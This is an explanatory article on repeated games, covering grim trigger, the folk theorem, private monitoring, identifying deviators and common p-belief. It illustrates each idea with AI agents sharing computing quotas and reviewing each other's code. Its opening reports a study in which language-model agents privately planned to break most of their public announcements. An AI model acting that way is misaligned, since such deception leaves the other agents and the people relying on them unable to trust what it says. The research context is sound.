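# Identifying who broke an agreement: repeated games with private monitoring and enforcement among AI systems

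## Agreements enforced by repetition, and what each agent can see

A repeated game is a model of a long-running relationship in which the same players face the same decision again and again, and each can base its choice on what it saw in earlier rounds. Economists use repeated games to study agreements that no court enforces, such as a cartel's output limits or a community's customs for managing a common resource. Members who keep such an agreement do so because breaking it today would lead the others to stop cooperating with them later.

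Software agents built on language models now make arrangements of this kind with one another, but their promises are unreliable. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three frontier models in six repeated games in which each agent planned privately, announced an action to the group and then acted. The same model kept all its announcements in some games and broke nearly all of them in others. In the conditions with the most deception, agents had already planned over 90% of the broken announcements in private. Agreements among such agents therefore need some form of enforcement, and one candidate is the threat of punishment in later rounds, which repetition makes possible.

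### Four agents and a shared resource

For example, four AI agents might share a pool of computing time, with a quota for each. In every round, each agent either keeps to its quota or exceeds it. An agent that keeps to its quota loses 1 in forgone work, but it makes the pool less congested, which gives each of the four agents, itself included, a benefit of 0.5. So if k agents comply, each complying agent gets 0.5k − 1 and each non-complying agent gets 0.5k.

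| Other agents complying | Payoff from complying | Payoff from not complying |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

Game theorists call this one-round game the *stage game*. In every row, an agent gets 0.5 more by not complying, so an agent that cares only about the current round exceeds its quota whatever it expects the others to do. The stage game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing its own strategy alone, is for all four to exceed their quotas. Each then gets 0, although each would get 1 if all four complied.

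Now let the agents play the stage game round after round. The *discount factor* δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight an agent puts on a payoff one round away relative to the same payoff now. An agent that receives u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on has the average discounted payoff

(1 − δ)(u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + …).

The factor 1 − δ keeps the total on the same scale as the stage-game payoffs, so an agent that gets 1 in every round has an average payoff of 1. A δ near 1 describes a patient agent. The discount factor δ can also represent the probability of another round, which may be the more natural reading for agents whose operators can switch them off.

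It matters that the agents do not know which round will be the last. If they know it is round 100, none of them has a reason to comply in that round, since no later round remains in which to punish a violation. Behaviour in round 99 then cannot affect round 100, so they have no reason to comply in round 99 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

### Grim trigger

The simplest way to enforce the quotas is a strategy called *grim trigger*, in which every agent complies until one deviates, and then all exceed their quotas forever. A *deviation* is any action or false report that departs from the agreed strategy.

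Whether the threat works is a matter of arithmetic. An agent that always complies has an average payoff of 1. An agent that deviates gets 1.5 once, while the other three are still complying, and 0 in every round after that, which comes to 1.5(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good when

1 ≥ 1.5(1 − δ), that is, when δ ≥ 1/3.

Delaying the deviation does not help, because the agent faces the same comparison in every round. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) gives the general condition: grim trigger holds if δ ≥ (best payoff − agreed payoff)/(best payoff − punishment payoff). With the numbers above, this threshold is (1.5 − 1)/(1.5 − 0), again 1/3.

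Patient agents don't need permanent punishment. Suppose the four exceed their quotas for a single round after a deviation and then go back to complying. The deviator gains 0.5 now and loses 1 in the next round, so the threat deters it when δ ≥ 1/2. Two rounds of punishment lower the threshold to about 0.37, and it approaches 1/3 as the punishment gets longer.

The punishers must also be willing to carry out their threats. Nash equilibrium does not guarantee this, since it allows threats that a punisher would abandon because carrying them out would hurt it too much. The usual refinement is *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, which requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium from every point the game could reach, including points reached only through a deviation. Grim trigger meets this requirement in the resource game because, once everyone else has stopped complying for good, an agent that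 complied alone would get −0.5 instead of 0 without changing what the others do later.

### The folk theorem

The four could enforce many arrangements, including full compliance, and the *folk theorem* describes the whole range. It got its name because game theorists in the 1950s knew the result before anyone had published it. Stating the theorem requires two more definitions.

A payoff vector, one number for each agent, is *feasible* if it is an average of payoffs that the stage game can produce. Agents can reach such averages by taking turns or by acting on a random signal they all see. If one agent in the resource game is exempt from its quota while the other three comply, the exempt agent gets 1.5 and the others get 0.5 each. If the exemption rotates, each agent averages about 0.75.

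An agent's *minmax payoff* is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold it when it responds as well as it can. In symbols,

mᵢ = min over α₋ᵢ of max over aᵢ of uᵢ(aᵢ, α₋ᵢ),

where uᵢ is agent i's payoff, aᵢ its own action and α₋ᵢ the possibly randomised actions of the others. In the resource game the worst that the other three can do is to stop complying. The fourth agent's best reply is to stop as well, so its minmax payoff is 0. No equilibrium of the repeated game can push an agent below this level if the others randomise independently, because the agent could always do better by replying to them round by round.

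With V for the set of feasible payoff vectors, let V* be the part of V in which every agent gets strictly more than its minmax payoff. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved the standard version for n players who all see one another's actions:

*If V\* has dimension n, then for every v in V\* there is a δ\* < 1 such that, whenever δ\* < δ < 1, the repeated game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which each agent i has average payoff vᵢ.*

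Agents that are patient enough can enforce any feasible arrangement that leaves each of them better off than the worst outcome the others could force on it.

The condition on dimension means, roughly, that the group can raise or lower one agent's payoff without moving everyone else's in step. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example that fails this condition, a game in which three players always receive identical payoffs. The minmax payoff is 0, but no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives an average payoff below 1/4, however patient the players are, because they cannot hurt a deviator without hurting themselves just as much. In the general proof, the punishment targets the deviator, whom the other players hold to its minmax payoff for a while before collecting a reward for doing so.

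An earlier version of the theorem, due to the economist James Friedman, uses a simpler threat. After any deviation, everyone returns permanently to a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. This threat supports only payoffs above what that equilibrium gives, which is often a smaller set than V*. But Manea (2016), in *Repeated Games*, points out that the two sets coincide when the equilibrium holds everyone to the minmax payoff. This is true of the resource game, so grim trigger can enforce every payoff there that the full theorem supports.

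Whether repetition can enforce an agreement, and at what δ, depends on the arrangement. If agent 4 is permanently exempt, each of the other three gets 0.5 for complying and could get 1 by deviating once, so the threshold rises from 1/3 to 1/2. If two agents are permanently exempt, the other two get 0 for complying. That is no better than their minmax payoff, so the threat of punishment cannot deter them from deviating at any δ.

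The theorem establishes what agents can enforce but doesn't predict what they will do. Never complying is also an equilibrium of the resource game at every δ, so the agents still need a way to settle on the better equilibrium. This is a practical worry with mixed groups of models. Shi and colleagues found that some models treated announcements as binding while others treated them as non-binding, and the resulting payoff gaps opened at the start and lasted through all ten rounds.

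### What each agent sees

So far every agent has seen everything, which repeated-game theory treats as one case of a more general set-up. After the agents choose their actions a, each agent i receives a signal yᵢ and sees only that signal. The full list of signals y has probability p(y | a). Wolitzky's MIT lectures, *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring* (2024), sort these monitoring structures into three kinds.

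Under *perfect monitoring*, every agent's signal is the full list of actions. For the computing pool, this means a shared log of which agents kept to quota in each round. The log records actions but not the probabilities with which agents chose them. If the agreement were that each agent checks a random tenth of its jobs for errors, a round without a check would be consistent with both honest play and cheating. Capitaine and colleagues study this problem and have the agents run statistical tests on one another's records before they punish.

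*Public monitoring* means that all agents see the same signal, which may be noisy. In the pool example, the signal is a meter reading that shows everyone the total usage. The standard example in economics is a cartel whose members see the market price but not one another's output, so they can't tell from the price alone whether a low price comes from cheating or weak demand. Similarly, if anything besides the four agents draws on the pool, they can't tell from the meter alone whether high usage comes from cheating.

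Noise lowers the payoff from grim trigger. Suppose the meter gives a false alarm in 5% of rounds when all four agents have complied. Even if nobody deviates, an alarm will eventually set off permanent punishment, and the average payoff falls from 1 to (1 − δ)/(1 − 0.95δ). That is 0.69 at δ = 0.9 and 0.17 at δ = 0.99. Patience makes the threat effective under perfect monitoring, but here it increases the loss, because a patient agent cares more about the long stretch after cooperation collapses. Wolitzky derives the same pattern in a two-player game, where less severe triggers recover part of the loss.

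In the general case, *private monitoring*, each agent receives its own signal of what the others did and does not see the others' signals. The economic example is a market in which each firm sees only its own sales and has to guess whether a bad month means a rival has secretly cut its price. The pool would have private monitoring if it kept four separate partial logs, with agent 1's log covering agent 2, agent 2's covering agent 3, agent 3's covering agent 4, and agent 4's covering agent 1. The entries can still be perfectly accurate. Wolitzky's *Topics in Repeated Games* (2024), from the same course, notes that theorists call monitoring "partial" or "network" when an agent sees each action either exactly or not at all.

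Suppose agent 3 exceeds its quota. Agent 2 sees this, but the logs of agents 1 and 4 show an ordinary round. If agent 2 follows grim trigger, it stops complying in the next round. Agent 1 then sees that agent 2 is over quota, but cannot tell from its own log whether agent 2 is punishing a deviation or deviating itself.

In the example, an agent that saw its exact payoff could work out how many others had complied, because a complying agent gets 1 if all did and 0.5 if one did not. Payoffs would then be an extra, rather good signal. The noisy meter and the partial logs therefore make sense only if agents do not observe their exact benefit each round. This is plausible when the benefit is that jobs finish somewhat sooner on a pool whose speed varies anyway.

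Once agents see different things, subgame perfection restricts their play very little, because there may be no later point at which everyone agrees on what has happened. Theorists instead use *sequential equilibrium*, which specifies each agent's beliefs about the past as well as its actions, and requires its play to be optimal given those beliefs at every point. Under public monitoring, agents can still base their play on the shared signal alone, which keeps the analysis close to that of perfect monitoring. Private monitoring provides no shared signal, and Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, traces the difficulty of these games to the players' lack of common information.

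Monitoring and patience also trade off against each other. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, proved a bound that holds in any Nash equilibrium, whether the noisy signals are public or private:

gain from deviating ≤ √( δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance ).

Detectability measures how far the deviation shifts the probabilities of the signals, and the variance is the variance of the agent's own payoff over the course of equilibrium play. If the four agents comply in nearly every round, the gain from deviating is about 0.5. The product of detectability and variance must then be at least 0.028 at δ = 0.9, but only 0.0025 at δ = 0.99. Patient agents can therefore manage with much poorer evidence, but they always need some. The variance can't be zero either, because when signals are noisy, bad ones must have consequences even in rounds when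 everybody complied.

### Where AI agents fall

The kind of monitoring AI agents have depends on who deploys them. A company that runs all four agents on its own machines could give them a shared log, and a cloud provider could publish a usage total. But agents that belong to different organisations usually have private monitoring, because each acts through its own tools and accounts, on machines the others cannot inspect.

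Current standards limit what one agent can see of another. Agent2Agent, or A2A, is a protocol through which one agent delegates work to another, and more than 150 organisations support it. As Ghumare explains in *A2A v1.0* (2026), it treats the agent at the other end as opaque. A client agent gets a card describing the other agent's skills, an identifier for the task, and the task's states, such as "working" or "completed". It does not get the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. If agent 1 delegates a job to agent 2, agent 1 learns that the job is done and what the result was, but the protocol does not cover how much of the pool agent 2 used or whose quota it charged.

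*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) distinguishes between what each agent observes, what all the agents observe, and what the mechanism observes, where the mechanism is the system that sets the rules and receives the agents' reports. In the paper's model, an agent's action can affect a public outcome while the action itself stays hidden, as when one agent's overuse slows the pool for everyone. An operator in the mechanism's position might have evidence that the agents lack, but the agents can use it to enforce agreements among themselves only if the operator shares it.

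Enforcement can still work under private monitoring. *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya 2022) proves that, outside exceptional cases, the folk theorem still holds for two players without communication, provided each player's signals can take enough different values. But in a two-player game, an agent that has kept the agreement has only one other agent to suspect, while agent 1, with its log of agent 2, has three. What would agent 1 and the others need to know before they could punish agent 3? What arrangement of logs would let them identify it? How much could the four agents still enforce if they never found out who broke the agreement?

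## Which punishments require knowing who deviated

*Detection* means knowing that someone broke an agreement, and *attribution* means knowing which agent did. An agent can detect a deviation without being able to attribute it. Suppose the meter on the computing pool is exact and only the four agents draw on it. If agent 3 exceeds its quota, the meter shows everyone that three agents complied and one did not. Agents 1, 2 and 4 have detected the deviation, but each knows only that one of the other three did it.

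A punishment aimed at one agent requires the other players to detect the deviation and identify the deviator. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) gives both requirements in its summary of the folk theorem, in which the other players switch to actions that make the deviator as badly off as possible. Grim trigger isn't aimed at anyone in particular, so players only need to detect that someone deviated.

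### Returning to a bad equilibrium

Grim trigger in the pool is a case of *Nash reversion*, the permanent return to a stage-game equilibrium. *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) used this return as a threat. The players switch to the same equilibrium whoever deviated, so they don't need to identify the deviator to start the punishment. They don't need to do so to carry it out either, because each player's part in the equilibrium is already its best reply to the others, and nobody has to watch or reward the punishers.

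With the exact meter, the four agents can enforce full compliance when δ ≥ 1/3, as they could with a complete log. All four need to see the meter, although some other equilibria work without shared detection.

A signal of one bit per round can be enough to support cooperation in a group of any size. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) describes a group of N players who learn only whether everybody cooperated in each round. A player's payoff is the fraction of players who cooperate, minus a fixed amount if it cooperates itself. If the pool's payoffs are scaled in this way, so that each complying agent adds 2/N to everyone's payoff instead of 0.5, the threshold for δ rises from 1/3 with four agents to just under 1/2 with a thousand, and stays below 1/2 for any number of agents.

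Nash reversion fails when the equilibrium isn't bad enough to deter a player from deviating. Suppose two firms choose how much to produce, and one agrees to produce less so that a larger rival can produce more. The smaller firm might then earn less than it would in the Nash equilibrium. Threatening to return to that equilibrium would not deter it from breaking the agreement, because it would prefer the punishment. To enforce the agreement, the rival must be able to push the firm's payoff below what it earns under the agreement, towards its minmax payoff.

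### Two players can minmax each other

With two players, this harsher punishment doesn't require knowing who deviated either. In Fudenberg and Maskin's strategy, if either player deviates, the two minmax each other for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the agreement. If either departs from the punishment, they restart it.

The punishment must be long enough to cancel the gain from deviating, but short enough that a player who sits through it and then returns to cooperation still averages more than its minmax payoff. Neither player then gains by interrupting the punishment, because a player being minmaxed can get at most its minmax payoff in that round, and deviating postpones the return to cooperation.

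In a two-player game, a player who has kept the agreement knows who broke it, since there is only one other player. Using that knowledge to punish only the deviator can make matters worse. An older method did this, and threatened to punish a punisher who refused. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example in which the punisher gets −2 in each round of punishment while the deviator gets 0. The punisher will accept this only under threat of a longer punishment, whoever carries out that punishment must be threatened with a still longer one, and so on. Each step requires a discount factor δ closer to 1, so the method fails for every δ below 1. Mutual minmaxing avoids this problem because both players undergo the same punishment and can end it only by completing it.

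### Three players may not be able to

Mutual minmaxing doesn't extend to three players, because there may be no way to minmax all of them at once. In Fudenberg and Maskin's example, three players each choose one of two options, and everyone gets 1 if all three choices match and 0 otherwise. To hold one player to 0, the other two must choose differently from each other. But with only two options, at least two of the three players always choose the same one, and the third can get 1 by joining them. Randomising can reduce this payoff, but some player can always get at least 1/4 on average.

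Knowing who deviated would not help when all agents have identical payoffs, but it can determine whether an agreement is enforceable when their payoffs differ. Suppose three agents each hold one hour of priority on a server. An agent can't use its own hour and must give it to one of the other two, for whom it is worth 1. Each agent has also agreed to run a security scan every round, which lowers its payoff by 0.3 and benefits only the server's owner. Normally each agent gives its hour to the next agent in a circle, so each gets 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

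Agents 2 and 3 can hold agent 1 to its minmax payoff of 0 by giving their hours to each other. But all three agents can't be held to 0 at once, because the three hours always go to someone. Suppose the owner announces when a scan is missing, but not whose it was. The deviator can keep behaving like an innocent agent. Taking an hour from one agent means giving it to another, and abandoning the scans would make the agents better off. So whatever the group plans to do after an announcement, at least one agent loses nothing by causing it. That agent can save 0.3 by skipping its scan, so the three cannot enforce regular scanning at any δ.

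If the owner says which agent skipped its scan, the other two can withhold their hours from it for one round. The deviator saves 0.3 now and loses 1 in the next round, so the threat deters skipping when δ ≥ 0.3.

### The three phases of the general proof

Fudenberg and Maskin's proof for three or more players relies throughout on knowing who deviated. They set everyone's minmax payoff to 0. To enforce payoffs v, they choose payoffs v′, with v′ᵢ slightly below vᵢ for every player i, and a small bonus ρ. Play moves through three phases, where j is the player who deviated.

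| Phase | What the players do | Payoff per round | Where the name enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Cooperation | Play the agreed actions | vᵢ for each player i | Only when someone deviates |
| B. Punishment | Minmax player j for T rounds | At most 0 for j; possibly a loss for the others | It determines whom to minmax |
| C. Reward | Play a new set of actions forever | v′ⱼ for j; v′ᵢ + ρ for every other player i | It determines who gets no bonus |

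If some player k deviates in phase B or C, phase B restarts with k as the target. The players ignore simultaneous deviations by two or more of them, since an equilibrium only has to rule out gains from deviating alone.

The length T must satisfy T + 1 > bᵢ/v′ᵢ, where bᵢ is the most that player i can get in one round. If bᵢ = 1.5 and v′ᵢ = 0.7, for example, two rounds are enough for patient players.

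Phase C gives the other players a reason to go through with phase B, in which they may do badly. Suppose punishing lowers a player's payoff by 1 in each of three rounds, and the bonus adds 0.1 in every round after that. Discounted to the start of the punishment, the loss is 2.71 and the bonus is 0.73 at δ = 0.9. At δ = 0.99, the loss is 2.97 and the bonus is 9.7. A patient player will therefore accept the loss, provided that it would lose the bonus by refusing. This requires the group to identify players who refuse to punish, as well as the original deviator.

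The group needs even more information when minmaxing requires the punishers to randomise. If a punisher prefers one of its actions to another, it will play the preferred one every time. To prevent this, the group adjusts each punisher's later payoff according to the action it took, so that it is indifferent between its actions. The others must then observe every punisher's actions, even if nobody deviates again.

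All of this assumes that the players learn immediately who deviated. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (Benso, 2025) studies players who see only their neighbours' actions. It adds a fourth phase, between cooperation and punishment, in which the players pass messages until all of them know who deviated and when.

### Why payoffs must differ by player

Phase C works only if the group can give a bonus to everyone except j, whichever player j is. The folk theorem's *full dimensionality* condition guarantees that it can.

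Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, found that a weaker condition is enough. No two players may have equivalent payoffs, where payoffs are equivalent if one always equals a constant plus a positive multiple of the other. Two agents that the same owner scores on their combined output would violate this condition, because punishing one would punish the other equally. If one of them deviates and the other is supposed to punish it, the threat to punish the second agent for refusing no longer works.

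When no two players have equivalent payoffs, the group can find one set of payoffs xⁱ for each player i such that

xⁱᵢ < xʲᵢ for every other player j.

Player i does worse in the arrangement that follows its own deviation than in one that follows another player's. Abreu and colleagues write the whole strategy as a list of states, with one punishment state and one subsequent state for each player, so the players have to know who deviated to know which state they are in. They also fix a small error in the 1986 proof, which overlooked that some payoffs v allow no v′ that is lower for everyone.

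Their condition is also necessary in games where the group can't hold any two players to their minmax payoffs at the same time. The scanning example is such a game. Agent 3 must give its hour to agent 1 or agent 2, so the group can't hold both of them to 0. In the computing pool, by contrast, all four agents are at their minmax payoffs when everyone exceeds its quota, so the group can use the same punishment for every deviator.

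### Excluding the deviator

Knowing who deviated can reduce the punishment's harm to the other agents, but it can't make the punishment harsher for the deviator, because universal overuse already holds every agent in the pool to its minmax payoff. If agents 1, 2 and 4 know that agent 3 deviated and can revoke its access, they can cut it off and go on complying. Agent 3 gets 0, as it would under grim trigger, but the other three get 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5 each instead of 0. This assumes that agent 3's share of the capacity leaves with it. If the others kept that share, they would lose less by excluding agent 3.

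Suppose exclusion is permanent. To see when the threat works, consider each size of group in turn:

- With four members, the payoffs are the same as under grim trigger, so an agent complies when δ ≥ 1/3.
- With three members, an agent that complies gets 0.5 per round. If it deviates, it gets 1 once and 0 afterwards, so it complies when 0.5 ≥ 1 − δ, that is, when δ ≥ 1/2.
- With two members, complying pays 0, so both exceed their quotas and get 0.

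The group of three needs the highest δ to keep cooperating, so exclusion is sustainable for δ ≥ 1/2. Exclusion requires more patience than grim trigger because the remaining agents must keep cooperating with one another for smaller payoffs.

With agent 3 back and complying, each of the three would get 1 instead of 0.5, so they have a reason to forgive it. *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (Hirshleifer and Rasmusen, 1989) opens with a parable about a tribesman who skips the hunt and argues that there will be more meat for everyone if he stays. The tribe expels him anyway. In the paper's model, each round begins with a chance to vote against other members, and a single vote expels a member for one round. A member that fails to vote against a deviator has itself deviated, and the others expel it in the next round. Everyone shares the benefit of keeping an extra member,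 but only those who failed to vote against it are punished for sparing it. Members therefore have to know who failed to vote, as well as who deviated in the first place.

Excluding the deviator for one round also works in the pool. The deviator gains 0.5 now and loses 1 in the next round, so the threshold is again 1/2. Each of the other agents loses only half a unit before the group returns to full size.

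Hirshleifer and Rasmusen also show that exclusion can enforce cooperation when everybody knows which round is the last, a case in which grim trigger fails. All members will defect in the last round anyway, so the others lose nothing by expelling someone from it, and the threat is credible. But being outside must be worse than being in a group that doesn't cooperate, and in the pool as described both give 0. If a cut-off agent got −1 instead, an agent that deviated in the second-to-last round would gain 0.5 and lose 1 a round later, which deters deviation when δ ≥ 1/2. Cooperation in earlier rounds then follows by the same reasoning.

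### The cost of collective punishment

If signals were perfect, the losses from punishment would hardly matter, because in equilibrium nobody would deviate and the group would never have to punish. With false alarms, these losses do matter. At δ = 0.9, a 5% false-alarm rate cut the average payoff under grim trigger to 0.69.

But much of this loss comes from punishing forever rather than from punishing everyone. The table compares grim trigger with milder responses, assuming that a real deviation always sets off the alarm. In the last two rows, the alarm also identifies a player, correctly after a real deviation and at random after a false alarm.

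| Response to an alarm | Name needed? | Average payoff at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone exceeds quota forever | No | 0.690 |
| Everyone exceeds quota for one round | No | 0.957 |
| Everyone exceeds quota forever, but after only 6% of alarms | No | 0.974 |
| The group cuts off the named agent for one round | Yes | 0.972 |
| The group cuts off the named agent for one round, but after only 58% of alarms | Yes | 0.984 |

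The third row is what Sugaya and Wolitzky call a tolerant trigger. A shared random draw determines whether to punish, with a probability just high enough to deter deviation. The last row applies the same idea to exclusion. Knowing who deviated reduces the loss from 2.6% in the third row to 1.6% in the last, a modest reduction for a group of four.

Identifying the deviator may also introduce errors. Capitaine and colleagues have agents test each opponent's record separately, so that a failed test identifies a suspect. Four independent tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, would produce at least one false alarm in about 19% of rounds. One of their methods limits the probability that compliant agents ever trigger a punishment, but it covers only deviators that follow the same pattern in every round. Their other method handles any deviation but doesn't limit false punishments over the whole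 game.

Targeted punishment has a much greater advantage in larger groups. Suppose each agent accidentally exceeds its quota in 5% of rounds, independently of the others. In a group of four, all comply in 81% of rounds. In a group of a hundred, all comply in only 0.6%, so a signal that someone exceeded their quota provides almost no information. The group could instead punish everyone when the number of violations passes a higher threshold. But then a single agent's choice rarely determines whether the threshold is passed, so the punishment must be very large to influence that choice.

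Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that with independent errors of this kind, collective punishment can support cooperation only if 1/(1 − δ), a measure of patience, grows roughly exponentially with the number of players. Better monitoring doesn't help, because a group that punishes everyone together uses only one bit of information, whether to punish or not. If the group instead audits a fixed fraction of its members at random each round, publishes the results and adjusts each member's payoff separately, patience only has to grow somewhat faster than the logarithm of the group's size. They give the example of the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a legal cartel of more than 7,000 producers. It monitors individual sales and can impound the syrup of a producer that breaks the rules, so members don't need to fear a general price war.

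Enforcement therefore doesn't always require identifying the deviator. Four agents with an exact meter, for example, can enforce full compliance even if they couldn't tell which of them had broken the agreement. A group does need to identify the deviator if it wants to spare the members that complied. It also needs to do so if the agreement gives some member less than that member would get under the harshest collective punishment, unless punishing a few suspects at once is enough.

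## When punishers must also know what the others know

Suppose agents 1, 2 and 4 in the computing pool each find out that agent 3 exceeded its quota. They may still fail to punish it, because none of them knows whether the other two found out as well.

In the pool, one agent punishing alone can't deter a deviation. If only agent 1 stops complying for a round, agent 3 gets 0.5 in that round instead of 1. That loss equals the 0.5 agent 3 gained by deviating but comes a round later, so it is too small a deterrent at any δ below 1. If all the others stop complying, agent 3 loses 1, which is enough to deter it when δ ≥ 1/2. Also, if agents 2 and 4 missed agent 3's deviation, they see only that agent 1 is over quota and may punish it. So each agent has reason to punish only if it expects the others to join in.

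### Mutual knowledge, common knowledge and common p-belief

A fact is *mutual knowledge* if everyone knows it. If the pool's operator privately emails each agent that someone exceeded a quota, the violation is mutual knowledge, but agent 1 doesn't know whether agent 2 got the same email. A fact is *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The operator could make the violation common knowledge by posting the notice on a page that all four agents must open together.

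The economist Robert Aumann formally defined common knowledge in 1976 without using the infinite list. In one equivalent version of his definition, an event is self-evident if everyone knows of it whenever it happens, and a fact is common knowledge when a self-evident event has happened that implies the fact. Posting the notice on the shared page is such an event.

In 1989, Dov Monderer and Dov Samet replaced certainty with probability in the definition of common knowledge. An event is *p-evident* if everyone assigns it a probability of at least p whenever it happens. A fact is *common p-belief* when some p-evident event has happened and, whenever that event happens, everyone assigns the fact a probability of at least p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* presents such approximations as more plausible models when strict common knowledge seems impossible.

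For example, the pool might have one meter that gives a false alarm in 5% of rounds and sends each agent a copy of the reading. Each copy has a separate 0.1% chance of being wrong. If everyone has complied and agent 1's copy shows an alarm, the other three copies show one too with probability 98%. An alarm on all four copies is therefore 0.98-evident. If each agent instead has its own meter, with the same 5% false alarm rate but independent errors, then when everyone has complied and agent 1's meter shows an alarm, the other three show one too with probability of about 0.01%. Each agent's evidence about the pool is about as good as before, but it now knows almost nothing about what the others saw.

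### Why simple triggers unravel

Independent errors are enough to make grim trigger fail. Suppose two agents review each other's code in every round. A careful review lowers the reviewer's payoff by 0.5 and raises the other agent's by 1.5, so both get 1 if both are careful and 0 if neither is. A careless agent with a careful partner gets 1.5, and the partner gets −0.5. Each agent privately receives a good or bad signal about the review it got. The signal is wrong 1% of the time, and the two agents' errors are independent.

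Grim trigger here means reviewing carefully until the first bad signal. With perfect signals it works when δ ≥ 1/3, as in the pool. With the 1% error rate, it fails:

1. Both agents are certain to review carefully in the first round.
2. Even a careful review sometimes produces a bad signal.
3. An agent that gets a bad signal in the first round therefore concludes that the signal is wrong. Bayes' rule leaves no other explanation, since the strategy gives a careless review probability zero.
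4. Because errors are independent, the agent learns nothing about its partner's signal. It is 99% sure that its partner got a good signal and will go on cooperating, exactly as it would be after a good signal of its own.
5. With the same beliefs after both signals, the agent acts the same way after both. If it is willing to cooperate after a good signal, it also cooperates after a bad one.
6. A careless review in the first round therefore has no consequences. Either agent can save 0.5 by deviating, so the two cannot sustain careful reviews.

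Hitoshi Matsushima proved a general version in 1991. If signals are independent, players don't randomise, and each player acts the same way whenever it has the same beliefs about what the others have seen and done, then every equilibrium consists of a stage-game Nash equilibrium in each round. More accurate signals don't help, as Jehiel and Samuelson emphasise in *The Analogical Foundations of Cooperation* (2023). The trigger fails at an error rate of one in a million as well as at 1%.

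Bhaskar and van Damme (1997), in *Moral Hazard and Private Monitoring*, attribute the difficulty to a lack of common knowledge about whether to continue cooperating or start punishing. Even when an alarm is public, the agents know it is false, because nobody deviates in equilibrium. They punish anyway because each expects the other to, so doubt about the partner's guilt can't fully explain the difficulty.

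### Which premises can be dropped

The argument holds only when monitoring is noisy. In the version of the pool with four partial logs, every entry is accurate, so if agent 2 sees an entry that shows agent 3 over quota, it knows that agent 3 deviated, even though it may not know what agents 1 and 4 will do.

The argument also needs the errors to be independent. If both code reviewers use the same unreliable test suite, a bad signal for one suggests a bad signal for the other. Let ε be the probability that a particular agent alone gets a wrong signal, and ξ the probability that both do. After a bad signal in the first round, an agent believes with probability ε/(ε + ξ) that its partner saw a good one. With independent errors this is 99%, but if half of each agent's errors are shared, it is only 50%. Bhaskar and Obara (2000), in *Belief-Based Equilibria in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with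 Private Monitoring*, show that when errors are rare, grim trigger can work without randomisation at some values of δ if

ε² < ξ(1 − 3ε − 2ξ).

Independent errors just fail this condition, so a slight positive correlation can be enough, though only for a narrow range of δ.

A third solution is to make the first round uncertain. *Efficiency in repeated prisoner's dilemma with private monitoring* (Sekiguchi, 1997) was the first paper to show nearly full cooperation from private signals in this way. Each player begins by choosing at random between grim trigger and permanent defection, with probabilities that leave the other player indifferent between the two. A bad signal could then mean the partner chose permanent defection.

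Suppose each reviewer decides with probability 3.7% to be careless in every round. A reviewer who sees a bad signal in the first round then believes with probability 79% that its partner will be careless in the next round, compared with 1% after a good signal. The reviewer now has a reason to respond differently to the two signals.

After many good signals, the agent can practically rule out that its partner was careless from the start. But *On the Role of Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games* (Sekiguchi, 2000) explains that if a bad signal then arrives, the partner may have received a false bad signal one round earlier and begun punishing. This is about as likely as an error in the agent's own latest signal, so the agent puts the chance that its partner has stopped cooperating at about one half. With the numbers used here, the agent continues cooperating only if it is at least 96% sure that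 its partner will too, so it punishes.

Those numbers require fairly impatient agents, with an effective δ of about 0.35. At δ = 0.9, an agent has so much to gain from cooperation that its partner would have to choose permanent carelessness more than 90% of the time to make it indifferent. Dividing the rounds among ten separate games solves this, because signals from round 1 then affect only rounds 11, 21, 31 and so on. Each game has an effective discount factor of 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, and the agents get an average of 0.94 out of a possible 1. Some initial defection is still needed, which Bhaskar and van Damme call Orwellian, because nobody would be willing to punish a violation if everyone were certain to keep the agreement.

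This construction extends to larger groups, even if each agent observes only one other. Sekiguchi's 2000 paper describes a ring of n traders, each of whom consumes the next trader's goods. If one trader stops making an effort, its customer notices and stops too, then that customer's own customer stops, and so on until the first trader to stop receives bad goods. No trader has to know who stopped first, but the deviator benefits for n − 1 rounds before being punished. With the reviewers' payoffs, cooperation therefore requires δⁿ⁻¹ > 1/3, which means δ > 0.69 for four traders.

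Other constructions abandon the premise that equal beliefs lead to equal actions, and keep every player indifferent whatever it believes about the others' signals.

Letting the agents talk does not always solve this problem. In Bhaskar and van Damme's example, two traders exchange fruit that sometimes spoils in transit. A trader that receives bad fruit could telephone the other to complain, and the complaint would then be common knowledge between them. But if they trade for only two seasons, neither will complain, because a trader with bad fruit believes that it spoiled in transit, and a complaint would start a punishment that hurts both of them. In games with no known last round, public reports can work if the players have a reason to report truthfully.

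### Confirmations and delays

Communication may also be unreliable. Ariel Rubinstein's *electronic mail game* of 1989 shows that two players can still be far from common knowledge after exchanging many messages. In a version for the pool, agents 1 and 2 can cut off agent 3 only if both revoke its access. If agent 3 has deviated and both revoke, each gains 1. An agent that revokes alone, or when there was no deviation, loses 2. An agent that does nothing gets 0.

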